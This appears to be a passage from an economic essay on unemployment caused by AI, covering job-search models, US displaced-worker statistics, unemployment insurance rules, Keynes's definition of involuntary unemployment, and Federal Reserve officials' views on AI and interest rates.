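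A firm replaces an employee with AI only if it would save more in pay over 12 periods than it costs to fire someone. If the human wage is 1 per period and firing costs 2, AI that costs 0.7 per period saves 3.6 in total, so the firm dismisses the employee. AI that costs 0.9 saves only 1.2, so the employee stays. The firm keeps its employees if AI costs more than about 83 percent of the wage. But it pays no firing cost when it turns down an applicant, so the firing cost protects only people who already have jobs.

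| Cost of AI (share of human wage) | Dismissals per run | Fewer people in work | Rise in unemployment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 22 | 12.2 | 4.1 |
| 0.8 | 22 | 20.9 | 7.0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 22.4 | 7.5 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 27.7 | 9.2 |

Surprisingly, people lose most when AI is no cheaper than they are, because cheaper AI lets firms grow. In the main version of the model, a firm's twelfth position is worth 0.98 per period, which is less than the human wage of 1 but well above an AI cost of 0.7. Firms end up with 12 or 13 positions each when AI costs 0.7 and about 11 when it costs as much as a person, and people get some of the extra positions. At equal cost, AI also takes many of the openings because not everyone looking for work manages to apply.

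Even when AI is cheap, some of the loss comes through hiring. When Fofanah raised the firing cost to 8, no firm dismissed anyone, but AI that cost 0.7 still left 5.0 fewer people in work. With dismissals allowed, the loss was 12.2. Most of the people dismissed found another job, but they competed with AI for openings while they looked. Laws that make dismissal expensive would prevent most of the loss in this case, but none of it when AI costs the same as a worker.

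Fofanah chose the parameters behind these numbers to show a mechanism, not to make a forecast. The results depend heavily on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Unemployment rises by 7.2 points with AI at 0.7 if they buy only a little more, and hardly rises at all if they buy much more. Wages in the model are fixed, so workers cannot compete by accepting lower pay.

When AI and human workers cost the same, unemployment still rises by 8.5 points even if each AI system sends only one application per period instead of five. But this result depends on firms filling a position with whoever has applied. A real employer who preferred a person at the same cost could keep the vacancy open for another week.

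### Can people lose a job they never had?

Fofanah calls everyone AI keeps out of work "displaced," including people no firm ever hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the word only for people who already had jobs, as American statisticians do.

Good arguments support the narrower usage. A laid-off worker loses pay she was living on, the use of skills that only her old firm needed, and perhaps a pension or health insurance. A graduate whose trainee post never opened had none of these to lose. Employers also fail to create jobs all the time, because rents are high or a competitor does well. If everyone who might have held one of those jobs counted as displaced, almost every worker would. Nozick would add that a firm is entitled not to hire, just as the people in his marriage example were entitled to choose someone else.

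Keynes's definition of involuntary unemployment, however, does not mention previous jobs. It concerns people who are willing to work at the going wage but whom employers are not hiring, and a graduate who would gladly take a junior programmer's salary is willing in this sense. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI had adjusted but base pay had not. Those who are hired therefore still get the going wage, and others would probably accept it if a firm offered it. Keynes's strict test also requires that more spending would lead firms to recruit trainees again.

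The two sides are partly arguing about different things, one about losing a job and the other about being out of work. The graduate has not been displaced, but if he is looking for work and would take the usual starting salary, his claim to be involuntarily unemployed is at least as strong as the laid-off claims processor's. If he gives up and takes a job in a café, he is not unemployed, though he may have lost the career he had planned.

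A firm that lets 28 posts lapse removes as many jobs as one that lays off 28 people, but a count of displaced workers includes only the layoffs. The layoffs probably do more harm to each person affected, because people plan their lives around jobs they have. But the freeze also leaves people without work they wanted, and they usually get less help. American unemployment insurance, for example, generally requires recent earnings from a job, so a graduate who has none cannot claim it.

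## Is staying unemployed a choice?

The programmer's employer laid her off, but she later turned down a job at $60,000, so from then on her unemployment was partly her choice. Lucas thought all unemployment was partly a choice, because people can always find some job. Economists who study job search ask what lowest offer a sensible person should accept.

### The reservation wage

In the simplest model of job search, offers arrive at random and a person has to accept or refuse each one as it comes. She does best to set a reservation wage and take the first offer that beats it. As Rogerson and Wright show in *Search-Theoretic Models of the Labor Market*, her reservation wage w* satisfies

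w* = b + k × (expected gain from offers above w*)

Here b is her weekly income while she searches, such as unemployment benefit. The expected gain is the average amount by which an offer exceeds w*, counting offers below w* as zero. k is larger when offers come more often and jobs last longer. If an offer comes every ten weeks on average and a job lasts about 100 weeks, k is roughly 100/10, or 10. The right-hand side is what a week of searching is worth to her, so she should refuse any job that pays less.

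Suppose b is $300, k is 10 and weekly wage offers are spread evenly from $600 to $1,000. Then w* is $800. Half of all offers exceed $800, by $100 on average, so the expected gain per offer is $50, and 300 + 10 × 50 = 800. She refuses the other half and is out of work for 20 weeks on average.

Now AI lowers all offers by $200, so they run from $400 to $800. Her reservation wage falls to about $636, a drop of less than $200, because her benefit has not changed. If she does not know that offers have fallen and still holds out for $800, she refuses every offer.

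AI could also make offers rarer. The table adds a case in which they come half as often.

| | Lowest pay worth accepting | Average time out of work | Wait for a first offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers of $600 to $1,000, every 10 weeks | $800 | 20 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Offers of $400 to $800, every 10 weeks | $636 | 24 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Offers of $400 to $800, every 20 weeks | $586 | 37 weeks | 20 weeks |

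In the last row she is the least choosy and is out of work the longest. Of the 37 weeks, 17 come from refusing offers, and she would have waited the other 20 even if she had taken the first job that came. Eckstein and van den Berg (2005), in *Empirical Labor Search*, call these two parts "choice (voluntary) and chance (involuntary)".

It is hard to measure how much unemployment comes from refusing job offers and how much from not getting them. Economists usually know how long people were unemployed and what pay they accepted, but not what they refused. Someone who gets many bad offers and someone who gets a few good ones can look the same in such data. Economists therefore have to assume something about the offers nobody took, and the answer depends heavily on that assumption. Eckstein and van den Berg describe several studies that used the same long-running survey of young Americans. One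 estimated that offers came in only about 1 percent of weeks and that people accepted nearly all of them, so unemployment was almost entirely due to chance. Another estimated that people refused more than three-quarters of their offers.

Rogerson and Wright write that unemployment is "at least partly a choice" in models where people can refuse job offers, but they add that this does not mean people enjoy being unemployed, any more than poor people enjoy consuming little.

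### Looking for work while working

The $800 figure assumes that a person stops getting offers once she has a job, which makes holding out more attractive. Rogerson and Wright also work out the case where she can keep looking. If offers come just as often to people with jobs, she should take anything that pays more than b, since accepting a bad job doesn't reduce her chance of getting a better one. In the first row of the table, even if offers come only half as often while she works, her reservation wage drops to about $576. That is below the worst offer, so she should accept the first job she is offered.

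This is a serious difficulty for anyone defending long searches, and it gives some force to Lucas's question of why people don't take temporary work in the meantime. Defenders have to argue that having a job gets in the way of looking for another. This is plausible for the programmer, whose interviews and coding tests can take up whole days, and who may worry that a future employer will see $60,000 as a sign of what she is worth. It is less plausible for a call-centre agent offered evening shifts in a shop.

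### Why people hold out for too much

The model assumes that people know what offers are like. In *A Contribution to the Empirics of Reservation Wages*, Krueger and Mueller (2014) interviewed unemployed people in New Jersey every week for up to 24 weeks and asked for the lowest pay they would accept. The answers predicted decisions about job offers fairly well, and better than people's previous pay did. People were more likely to accept an offer above the figure they had stated.

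But reservation wages fell by only 0.05 to 0.14 percent a week, mostly among older people and those with savings. Even at the faster rate, someone who starts at $800 would still want about $773 after 24 weeks, and would take about three years to get down to $636. Reservation wages in New Jersey started higher and fell more slowly than a standard search model predicts. Krueger and Mueller suggest that many people keep misjudging their prospects, or judge whether an offer is fair by their old pay.

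Some job seekers are too pessimistic about their chances. In *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*, Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026) identified a large group of them in France, who searched little and set their reservation wages low. In an experiment with 52,465 job seekers, the public employment service encouraged people in this group to search harder and aim higher, and told them what pay was attainable. Their reservation wages rose by 1.9 percent. Among those who had been searching least, the chance of finding work rose by 2.9 percentage points. But in a German trial that Crépon and colleagues discuss, information about wages raised people's reservation wages and slowed their return to work.

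The French job seekers' stated beliefs hardly changed, though their behaviour did. So a person might not lower her demands just because someone tells her that pay in her occupation has fallen.

### The programmer's $60,000

Whether the programmer was right to refuse depends on the offers she could expect next. Suppose she has $20,000 a year while she searches, jobs last about 100 weeks, and she could not look for another job while working.

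| Offers she can expect | Lowest pay worth accepting | What to do with $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 to $120,000, every 20 weeks | $87,000 | Refuse |
| $50,000 to $90,000, every 20 weeks | $64,000 | Refuse |
| $50,000 to $90,000, every 50 weeks | $53,000 | Accept |

In the second row, her refusal is a sound choice, and would be even if she knew everything about the market. If she is in the third row but thinks she is in the first, she is staying unemployed because of a mistake. It seems harsh to call that voluntary, since she would take the job if she knew the facts. Such a mistake may also be hard to avoid when AI tools change what employers want within months, because her best evidence about pay is what she and her friends earned last year.

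She might instead know that offers are poor now and expect them to recover. Waiting a year would cost her $40,000 compared with taking the job. If pay recovered and she earned $110,000 a year instead of $60,000 for the next two years, she would gain $100,000. A 40 percent chance of recovery would roughly justify the wait, if taking the $60,000 job would prevent her from getting the higher pay later.

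Judging by history, a laid-off worker has some reason to expect another job, but less reason to expect her old pay. Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong of Goldman Sachs write that unemployment caused by labour-saving technology has usually disappeared after two years. But people can stop being unemployed by taking worse jobs, and other research from the same bank suggests that many did.

That work, by Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, followed more than 20,000 Americans born in the 1950s and 1960s or in the 1980s. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*, they compared people who lost jobs in the occupations that technology had shrunk most with people who lost jobs elsewhere. The first group took about a month longer to find work and lost over 3 percent more of their real pay when they did. Over ten years, their real earnings grew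 nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Mei and Rindels attribute much of this to people moving into more routine work.

Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much, because they changed occupation more readily. People who took vocational or technical training within three years also did somewhat better, though they may have been more determined to begin with. If AI follows the same pattern, the programmer's best hope may be to look for a different kind of work rather than wait for programming pay to recover. But the study assigned people to the technology group by occupation, so some of them will have lost their jobs for other reasons.

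### What displaced workers found

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' displaced worker questions show that in January 2026, 66.1 percent of long-tenured displaced workers were employed again, 18.3 percent were unemployed and 15.7 percent were out of the labour force. These shares were almost the same as two years earlier, and they varied a good deal by age and type of work.

| Displaced long-tenured workers | Employed | Unemployed | Out of the labour force |
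|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 to 54 | 72.9% | 18.1% | 9.0% |
| Aged 55 to 64 | 57.3% | 21.8% | 20.8% |
| Aged 65 and over | 38.6% | 12.4% | 48.9% |
| From office and administrative jobs | 63.9% | 29.5% | 6.7% |
| From professional and technical services | 59.4% | 31.0% | 9.6% |
| From factory production jobs | 65.2% | 13.0% | 21.9% |

Office workers and production workers were about equally likely to have found a job. Among those who hadn't, most office workers were still looking, while most production workers had stopped. This could mean that office workers whose jobs AI can do are having trouble finding new ones. But interviewers reached only about a hundred of them, and some may have lost their jobs only weeks before the interview.

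Pay has worsened more clearly. Among people who had lost full-time jobs and were working full-time again, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent in January 2024. Just over a quarter had taken a pay cut of 20 percent or more. These figures leave out 197,000 people who went from full-time to part-time work. Part of the fall may be due to inflation, since the bureau appears to compare dollar amounts without adjusting for it, and fast-rising wages after 2021 made it easier to match an old salary.

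Using the January 2024 survey and correcting for inflation, *Too fast to adjust* (2026) found that young displaced workers who found jobs typically earned about 95 percent of their former weekly pay, compared with 92 percent for those of prime working age and only 74 percent for older workers. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found in 1993 that the long-term losses of the laid-off Pennsylvania workers averaged about 25 percent of their earnings a year.

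Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) provides some evidence on where call-centre workers go, using data on careers in middle-income countries. Half of those who moved went to other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 percent reached technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher.

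The data do not show how many of these people had a choice about moving, and some surely left for shorter commutes or because they hated phone work. The industry is also still growing in some places. Call-centre employment in the Philippines rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, to 2 million, according to industry figures reported by Fortune. Still, many people leaving the same work have not found the old pay that an agent may ask for.

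### Savings and the freedom to refuse

People with savings can afford to wait for a suitable job, but people with little money have to settle for a worse one. Brookings' *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* cites a 2008 study by the economist Raj Chetty, which found that people with more cash in reserve take longer to find work but end up in jobs that suit them better.

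The length of someone's unemployment is a poor guide to how freely she chose it. Suppose two laid-off workers are each offered a job at half their old pay. One has $40,000 in the bank, refuses the offer, and is still unemployed in the spring. The other accepts because her rent is due on Friday. Only the first looks voluntarily unemployed, and she did have an acceptable alternative to the job. The second had none, but because she took the job, the unemployment figures no longer include her.

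*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* tries to estimate how many people are in each position. It scores 356 occupations on characteristics that help workers change jobs. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations that score above the median. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workers studied, are much less well placed to change jobs. The scores are averages for whole occupations, so the 26.5 million will include many people with no savings.

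### Leaving the labour force

A person can also stop looking for work. About 60 percent of the long-tenured displaced workers who were out of the labour force in January 2026 were 55 or older, although that age group made up a third of those displaced.

The search model can also explain why someone retires early. Since the reservation wage is what a week of searching is worth, a person should stop searching if retiring is worth more to him. Suppose a 61-year-old man values his pension and free time at $700 a week, and would give up the pension if he went back to work. He looks for a job when searching is worth $800 a week, but retires when AI lowers wage offers and searching is worth only $636. He chose to retire, and perhaps he is content, but he would still be looking if offers had not fallen.

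Older people also have less reason to search, because they have fewer years in which to enjoy a better job, and they have a harder time finding one. Brookings cites research by Henry Farber showing that people aged 55 to 64 who lost jobs in the Great Recession, which began in late 2007, were about 16 percentage points less likely to find work than those aged 35 to 44. The table does not distinguish people who retire because they can't find work from those who retire because they want to.

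Some of the people in that table would have retired by now anyway. Almost half of the displaced workers aged 65 or over were out of the labour force, and layoffs don't explain all of that. The figures also fluctuate. Among displaced men aged 55 to 64, the share out of the labour force fell by 17 percentage points in two years, to 19.6 percent, but interviewers reached little more than a hundred men in that group.

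### Which jobs a claimant may refuse

Unemployment insurance offices stop paying people who refuse "suitable work" without good cause, so the definition of suitable work determines when staying unemployed becomes the claimant's responsibility. The offices must judge this without an estimate of the claimant's reservation wage.

At a minimum, federal law bars states from denying unemployment benefits to someone for refusing a new job whose pay, hours or conditions are substantially worse than those usual for similar work in the area. A programmer could therefore refuse $60,000 if similar programming jobs nearby paid $100,000. But the comparison is with similar jobs as they are now, so if AI has pulled programmers' pay down to $60,000 across the city, the offer meets the federal standard. The standard also doesn't protect the claims processor if she is offered a parcel delivery job at the usual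 rate.

Protection against a drop in status or pay comes from state law. States generally consider a claimant's training, experience and past earnings, and expect claimants to be less selective as time passes. Under a 2022 Iowa law, a job offered in the first week of unemployment must pay 100 percent of the claimant's former weekly wage to count as suitable. The figure drops to 90 percent in the second and third weeks, 80 percent in the fourth and fifth, 70 percent in the sixth to eighth, and 60 percent after that.

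In Iowa, the programmer could refuse $60,000 for as long as her benefits lasted, since 60 percent of $110,000 is $66,000. If the processor earned $28 an hour and could get $18 delivering parcels, she could refuse that job because of its pay for eight weeks, but not in the ninth. Iowa expects people to lower their pay demands by 40 percent in about two months, while the unemployed people in New Jersey had lowered theirs by 1 to 3 percent in nearly six months.

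The federal Extended Benefits programme, which pays for additional weeks of benefits in states with high unemployment, is stricter. If a claimant is unlikely to find work in her usual occupation soon, she must accept almost any job she can do that pays more than her benefit and at least the minimum wage. This is a reasonable way to move people out of disappearing occupations. But it means that the more completely AI has taken over someone's occupation, the fewer jobs she can refuse without the state treating her unemployment as her choice.

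## Does the line hold when the cause is a technology?

Under Keynes's test, people are involuntarily unemployed if more spending would put them back to work at the going wage. He was writing about slumps, in which employers lay people off because they have too few customers. An employer that installs software may have as many customers as ever and still need fewer people.

### Twenty layoffs at two insurers

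Suppose two insurers each employ 100 claims processors at $28 an hour. The first loses a fifth of its business in a recession and lays off 20 people. The second keeps all its business but buys software that settles a fifth of the claims, and it also lays off 20. The two groups have the same skills and bills, and they apply for the same jobs.

When spending recovers, the first insurer has 2,000 claims a day again and needs all 100 processors. The second insurer had 2,000 claims a day all along, and its remaining staff settle 1,600 of them. It would need 100 processors again only if claims rose to 2,500 a day, 25 percent above normal. If the software settled every claim, higher spending would not bring back any of the jobs.

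Spending can still create other jobs for the second group. A hospital might hire billing clerks at $24 an hour, or a courier might hire drivers at $18. But if nearly everyone else who wants a job has one, extra spending mostly raises prices.

The going wage is also unclear for someone whose occupation is shrinking. It could be the $28 that the remaining processors earn or the $18 she could get as a driver. Keynes avoided this problem by adding up all employment and weighting each hour by its pay. If all 20 processors become drivers, they all still have jobs, but their employment by his measure falls by 36 percent.

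### What Keynes set aside

Keynes knowingly left out the effects of technological change. He agreed with the classical economists that employment can generally rise only if real wages fall, but he limited this claim to "a given organisation, equipment and technique". Later in the book, he listed the things he took as given, including workers' skills, consumers' tastes and the existing technique. He added that he was leaving aside the effects of changes in these things, not assuming that they were constant.

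Keynes also admitted that his choice of what to take as given was somewhat arbitrary. He left out factors that seemed to change too slowly, or to matter too little, to have much effect on employment in the short run. Technique in office work fit that description reasonably well in 1936. It fits poorly in claims processing or programming in 2026, so by Keynes's criterion technique should no longer be taken as given in those occupations.

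Inventions play one part in Keynes's theory, by changing the profit that firms expect from new equipment and so how much they invest. The theory explains well why an electrician has a job wiring a data centre, but it does not cover what happens to the processors' jobs once the software in the data centre is running.

If there is little other unemployment, the second group must fit into Keynes's two older classes, frictional and voluntary unemployment. Frictional unemployment includes "time-lags consequent on unforeseen changes" and the delay in moving from one kind of work to another, as when a processor retrains as a bookkeeper. Voluntary unemployment includes people who respond slowly to change, such as a processor who holds out for $28. Neither woman is involuntarily unemployed, but a former colleague at the first insurer who did the same work and wants the same job is.

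### Should we accept that result?

The best reason to accept this classification is that Keynes meant his classes to show which remedy would work. If a government mistook the second group for victims of weak spending, it would spend more and push up prices, and the insurer would still not need them. For frictional unemployment, Keynes mentioned improvements in "organisation or in foresight". Today that might mean training, help with finding jobs and earlier notice of layoffs. A government can do all of this, and pay benefits too, without calling the unemployment involuntary. On this view, the classification is correct and only the word "voluntary" is misleading.

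One objection is that frictional unemployment is supposed to be short. Keynes described the frictionally unemployed as "between jobs", but that does not fit a 58-year-old processor who never finds comparable work.

The classification also depends on events that have nothing to do with her. Suppose a recession begins a year after the second insurer replaced her. More spending would now create jobs that she could do, so she may be involuntarily unemployed in Keynes's sense. When the recession ends, she is frictionally unemployed again, though she has been looking for the same kind of job throughout.

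These objections show that whether spending would help and whether the person chose to be unemployed are different questions, but they do not show that Keynes was wrong about the remedy. In a slump the two questions usually have the same answer, because spending can fix a shortage of customers and no single worker can. When software has left too little work for people, no single worker can fix that either, but spending does not cure it. So if someone fails Keynes's test, that is a good reason not to rely on spending, but it does little to show that she chose to be out of work.

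### Ricardo, Wicksell and the young idea of technological unemployment

Economists had argued about machines and jobs for more than a century before the *General Theory*. David Ricardo, the leading English economist of his time, at first believed that machinery benefited everyone. He changed his mind in a chapter he added to his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821, where he wrote that replacing labour with machinery "is often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers".

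Ricardo's example was a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on wages. His workers produce £15,000 worth of food and other necessities, which leaves him £2,000 in profit. One year he has half of them build a machine instead, so they produce only £7,500 worth of necessities. After taking his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left for wages. He is no poorer, since he now owns a machine worth £7,500, but he has £7,500 less to spend on wages, and the workers he used to pay with that money lose their jobs. Ricardo thought the harm would be smaller if machines arrived gradually and capitalists paid for them out of new savings.

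The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell replied around 1900 that this unemployment could not be the final outcome. The unemployed workers would compete for jobs and wages would fall. Some employers would then find the old methods profitable again, and wages would keep falling until everyone had work. For example, a small insurer might choose software that costs $24 an hour over a processor who earns $28, but employ the processor if the wage fell to $23. Wicksell concluded that total output would be higher than before, because the machines would be running and nobody would be idle.

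Wicksell's argument resembles the classical theory that Keynes attacked. If wages are free to fall, unemployment caused by machines cannot last, and anyone still out of work must be refusing the new wage. The argument gives no reason to expect that the new wage will be a good one.

In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes described "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. Spending is not part of this definition. He called this unemployment "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and expected living standards in rich countries to be four to eight times higher within a hundred years. So six years before the *General Theory*, Keynes had a name for what happened to the second group of processors, but he did not make it a separate category in that book.

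The historical record supports his optimism about new uses for labour. Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, noted in a February speech that 60 percent of today's occupations did not exist in 1940, citing research by David Autor and colleagues. But that change took more than eighty years, and a processor who loses her job at 50 has about fifteen years of work left.

### Why automation tends to remove good jobs

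A worker can lose a lot to automation even if Wicksell was right and she soon finds another job. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that employers have the most reason to automate jobs with large rents, meaning jobs that pay well above what the worker could earn elsewhere. This is because an employer compares the cost of a machine with the wage it pays, not with the worker's alternatives.

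Suppose an insurer pays a claims processor $28 an hour and a receptionist $19, and each could earn $18 in her next best job. Software could do either job for $24 an hour. The insurer replaces the processor, which saves $4 an hour, and keeps the receptionist. The processor loses $10 an hour if she moves to her next best job, whereas the receptionist would have lost only $1.

The insurer gains $4 an hour by replacing the processor and she loses $10, so together they are $6 an hour worse off. Over a year of 2,000 hours, the 20 processors at the second insurer would lose a total of $400,000 and the insurer would save $160,000. A pay cut to $23 would have been better for both sides, but Davis and Krolikowski found in Illinois that employers rarely propose one.

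In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, employers pay these rents to discourage slacking. Software needs no such incentive, so the insurer can save the rent as well as the labour.

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested their argument on American data from 1980 to 2016. Groups of workers more exposed to automation lost rents, and pay within those groups became more equal, as one would expect if the best-paid jobs had gone first. They estimate that these inefficient losses cancelled 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation. The data end before generative AI, and much of the automation they cover took place in factories. But AI can now do a lot of well-paid office work, so many jobs with rents are exposed to it.

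Keynes, Lucas and the statisticians were all trying to explain or count unemployment. By their definitions, a processor who starts driving for $18 an hour the week after her layoff is not unemployed, even though she earns $20,000 a year less and did not choose the pay cut.

### Layoffs that need both a slump and a machine

The comparison between the two insurers assumes that each had only one reason to cut jobs. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020) that the two reasons often occur together. They studied routine jobs, such as clerical and assembly work, which follow set procedures and have been disappearing from the American economy since the 1980s. Nearly all the losses occurred in or around recessions. Total employment recovered slowly after the recessions of 1991, 2001 and 2008–09 because the routine jobs did not come back.

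This pattern has two plausible explanations. Reorganising an office costs less when there is little business to disrupt, and managers find it easier to justify layoffs when sales are down. Suppose a third insurer installs the software in a good year but keeps all 100 processors to avoid severance costs and bad feeling. When a recession comes, it lays off 20, and when business recovers, it finds it can manage without them.

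The result of Keynes's test for these 20 people depends on when it is applied. Before the layoffs, more spending would have kept them at work. Afterwards, the same spending will not bring them back, because the insurer has already paid the cost of dismissing them. A government that waits to see whether the jobs return will lose the chance to save those jobs, though it might only have saved them until the next recession.

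Jaimovich and Siu's pattern may not be general. *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (2017), by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, covers 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. After recent recessions, employment did not recover more slowly in industries that relied more on routine work or used more robots, and middle-skill employment did not recover more slowly either. So technology may explain jobless recoveries in the United States but not in general, or something else may have slowed American hiring.

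### Aggregate or structural? The Richmond Fed's answer

In August 2026 Borovičková and Macaluso, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, tried to separate the two causes in current data. They first found, in *The Ins and Outs of Long-Term Unemployment* (2026), that unemployment had risen almost entirely because unemployed people were taking longer to leave unemployment. Few people were moving from jobs into unemployment, but since 2023 the rate at which unemployed people found jobs had declined, most of all among people out of work for 27 weeks or longer. The gap between their job-finding rate and that of the recently unemployed had previously widened only in recessions.

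*Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* sorts people by how firmly attached they are to work, as inferred from their employment histories. "Primary" workers, about 55 percent of the population, are almost always employed. "Secondary" workers, about 14 percent, also keep coming back to work but are unemployed more often. "Tertiary" workers, the other 31 percent, are often outside the labour force.

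| Fall in the monthly job-finding rate | Primary workers | Secondary workers |
|---|---|---|
| Great Recession | 19 points | 10 points |
| November 2022 to September 2025 | 13 points | 2 points |

A recession usually hurts both people with stable careers and people who often change jobs. In the recent period, people with stable careers had much more trouble finding work than before, while those who often change jobs had only slightly more. Borovičková and Macaluso then divided workers by AI exposure and found that job-finding rates had fallen furthest in the more exposed occupations. The rate for new entrants also fell, but modestly compared with the rate for people who had lost or quit a job. This seems to conflict with the payroll evidence that AI mostly affects the young. Both could be true if young people who cannot get exposed jobs are finding other work.

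*Aggregate or Structural?* estimates how much each group contributed to the overall decline in the rate of leaving unemployment between July 2023 and March 2026. It treats changes common to all groups as aggregate, meaning due to general conditions, and the widening gap between primary and secondary workers as structural. According to the Richmond Fed's *Appendix* (2026), a group's contribution is the change in its rate of leaving unemployment multiplied by its average share of the unemployed. A second term, for changes in those shares, accounted for less than 3 percent of the total.

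The group whose chance of leaving unemployment falls most may account for less of the overall decline than one would expect. Suppose, as an invented example, that one in five unemployed people is a primary worker from an exposed occupation, and that this group's monthly chance of leaving unemployment drops by 12 percentage points while everyone else's drops by 6. The first group contributes 0.2 × 12, or 2.4 points, to the overall decline, and the others contribute 0.8 × 6, or 4.8 points. The first group therefore accounts for only a third of the decline, although its own rate fell twice as far.

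The actual results were similar. Primary workers in highly exposed occupations had the largest fall but accounted for at most about a third of the total. Primary and secondary workers in less exposed occupations together accounted for about half. Borovičková and Macaluso conclude that AI is an important cause but not the main one, and that retraining people from exposed occupations would not address most of the problem.

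The measure of exposure, which predates ChatGPT, compares occupations with the tasks described in AI patents. Programmers, financial analysts and engineers score high, so the measure may also pick up a weak market for technology workers that had other causes. The calculation could also err in the opposite direction. If a laid-off analyst applies for a job managing a shop, she makes it harder for an unemployed shop manager to find work, but the calculation attributes his longer search to general conditions. The rates in the final step also count people who leave unemployment because they stop looking for work, so they don't measure only how often people find jobs.

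Employ America's *It Wasn't a Recession* instead attributes much of the rise in unemployment to more people entering the labour force. Participation among people aged 30 to 64 rose strongly over three years, and employment also rose in most prime-working-age groups. The weakness it found was concentrated among people aged 16 to 29. Borovičková and Macaluso agree that more people were entering unemployment from outside the labour force, but they found the effect too small to be the main reason for the rise. The unemployment rate has since fallen to 4.0 percent, so part of the rise has been reversed.

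Even if the Richmond estimates are right, they show only that job-finding fell for everyone, which is what "aggregate" means here. The unemployment is involuntary in Keynes's sense only if more spending would bring the jobs back, and central bankers have to judge whether it would.

### What interest rates can do about AI

The Federal Reserve is responsible for both employment and prices, and it can encourage spending by lowering interest rates, so its officials face Keynes's question in practice. In February 2026 two of its governors said that lower rates would probably do little for people who had lost work to AI.

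Cook (2026), in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, argued that unemployment can rise in a productivity boom without an increase in slack, meaning people and equipment that extra spending could put to use. Lower interest rates might then be unable to reduce AI-caused unemployment without adding to inflation. She thought education and training policies might suit the problem better. A week earlier, Barr (2026) made the same distinction in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, saying that monetary policy can deal with a downturn but not with the structural factors that determine employment in the long run.

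Barr added that officials may be unable to tell in real time which kind of change they are seeing, and that parts of the labour market may change structurally while others do not. The Fed could mistake a slump for the effects of AI and leave people out of work whom lower rates could have helped. It could also cut rates in response to job losses that AI caused, which would raise inflation and leave the processors unemployed.

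Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, has been more hopeful. He has argued that AI could make the economy more efficient, allowing it to grow faster without more inflation, which might let the Fed lower rates. If so, the trade-off Cook described would be milder, because the Fed could let spending grow until other employers wanted the displaced workers. But Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, reports that many of Warsh's colleagues blame the building of data centres for rising prices. Philip Jefferson, the vice chair, also said that permanently faster productivity growth could raise interest rates, because firms would want to borrow more to invest.

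The Fed has little room to test Warsh's idea for now. *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk* (Saphir, 2026) reports that inflation by the Fed's preferred measure was 3.4 percent in August 2026, well above its 2 percent goal, and that the Fed raised its rate by a quarter of a point in September. Under Keynes's third-chapter test, an economy in which extra spending mainly raises prices is at or near full employment. Most people who lost work to AI in the autumn of 2026 would therefore not be involuntarily unemployed in Keynes's sense.

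Warsh described three scenarios at a conference in San Francisco on 16 November, and stressed that they were not forecasts. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) gives his account of each. In the best one, growth is strong and the country stays close to full employment. In the second, growth is also strong, but automation and the difficulty of changing jobs push unemployment above its full-employment level. Barr had described a similar future differently, as one in which unemployment is higher even when the economy is healthy. The difference matters for policy because the Fed has a reason to cut rates if unemployment is above its full-employment level, but not if that level itself has risen.

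In Warsh's third scenario, AI disappoints investors, share prices fall and the economy slows. Unemployment would then rise because the technology did too little, and the layoffs would be the kind Keynes had in mind. A processor could lose her job to AI in the second scenario or to the slowdown in the third, but more spending would clearly restore her job only in the third.

### When the market wage is too low to live on

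All of this assumes that people who lose work to AI can eventually find other work that pays enough to live on. Barr also described a "jobless boom", in which AI spreads so fast that a large share of the population becomes "essentially unemployable". Many economists would object that there is always something for people to do, an argument that goes back to Ricardo.

Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. They gain when each specializes in the goods where it has a comparative advantage, meaning that it gives up less of other goods to make them than the other country would. The writer Noah Smith applied this to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He argued that as long as computing power is limited, using it for everything AI does better than people would be wasteful, so it should go to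 the tasks where AI's lead is greatest and people will do the rest.

Suppose an AI system running on one server can settle 60 claims or review 10 contracts in an hour. A person can settle 4 claims or review a fifth of a contract in that time, so the AI system is 15 times faster at claims and 50 times faster at contracts. If customers pay $30 for a contract review, an hour on the server is worth $300, and each claim it settles costs $5 in lost contract reviews. A person who settles 4 claims an hour is then worth $20 an hour to an employer, so it makes sense to hire her even though the AI system is far better at her job.

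The weakness is that her wage depends on the server's hourly rental price. She settles one-fifteenth as many claims as the server could, so she can earn at most one-fifteenth of that price.

| Price of an hour on the server | Cost of settling a claim by AI | Most an employer would pay a person per hour |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | $5.00 | $20.00 |
| $30 | $0.50 | $2.00 |
| $3 | $0.05 | $0.20 |

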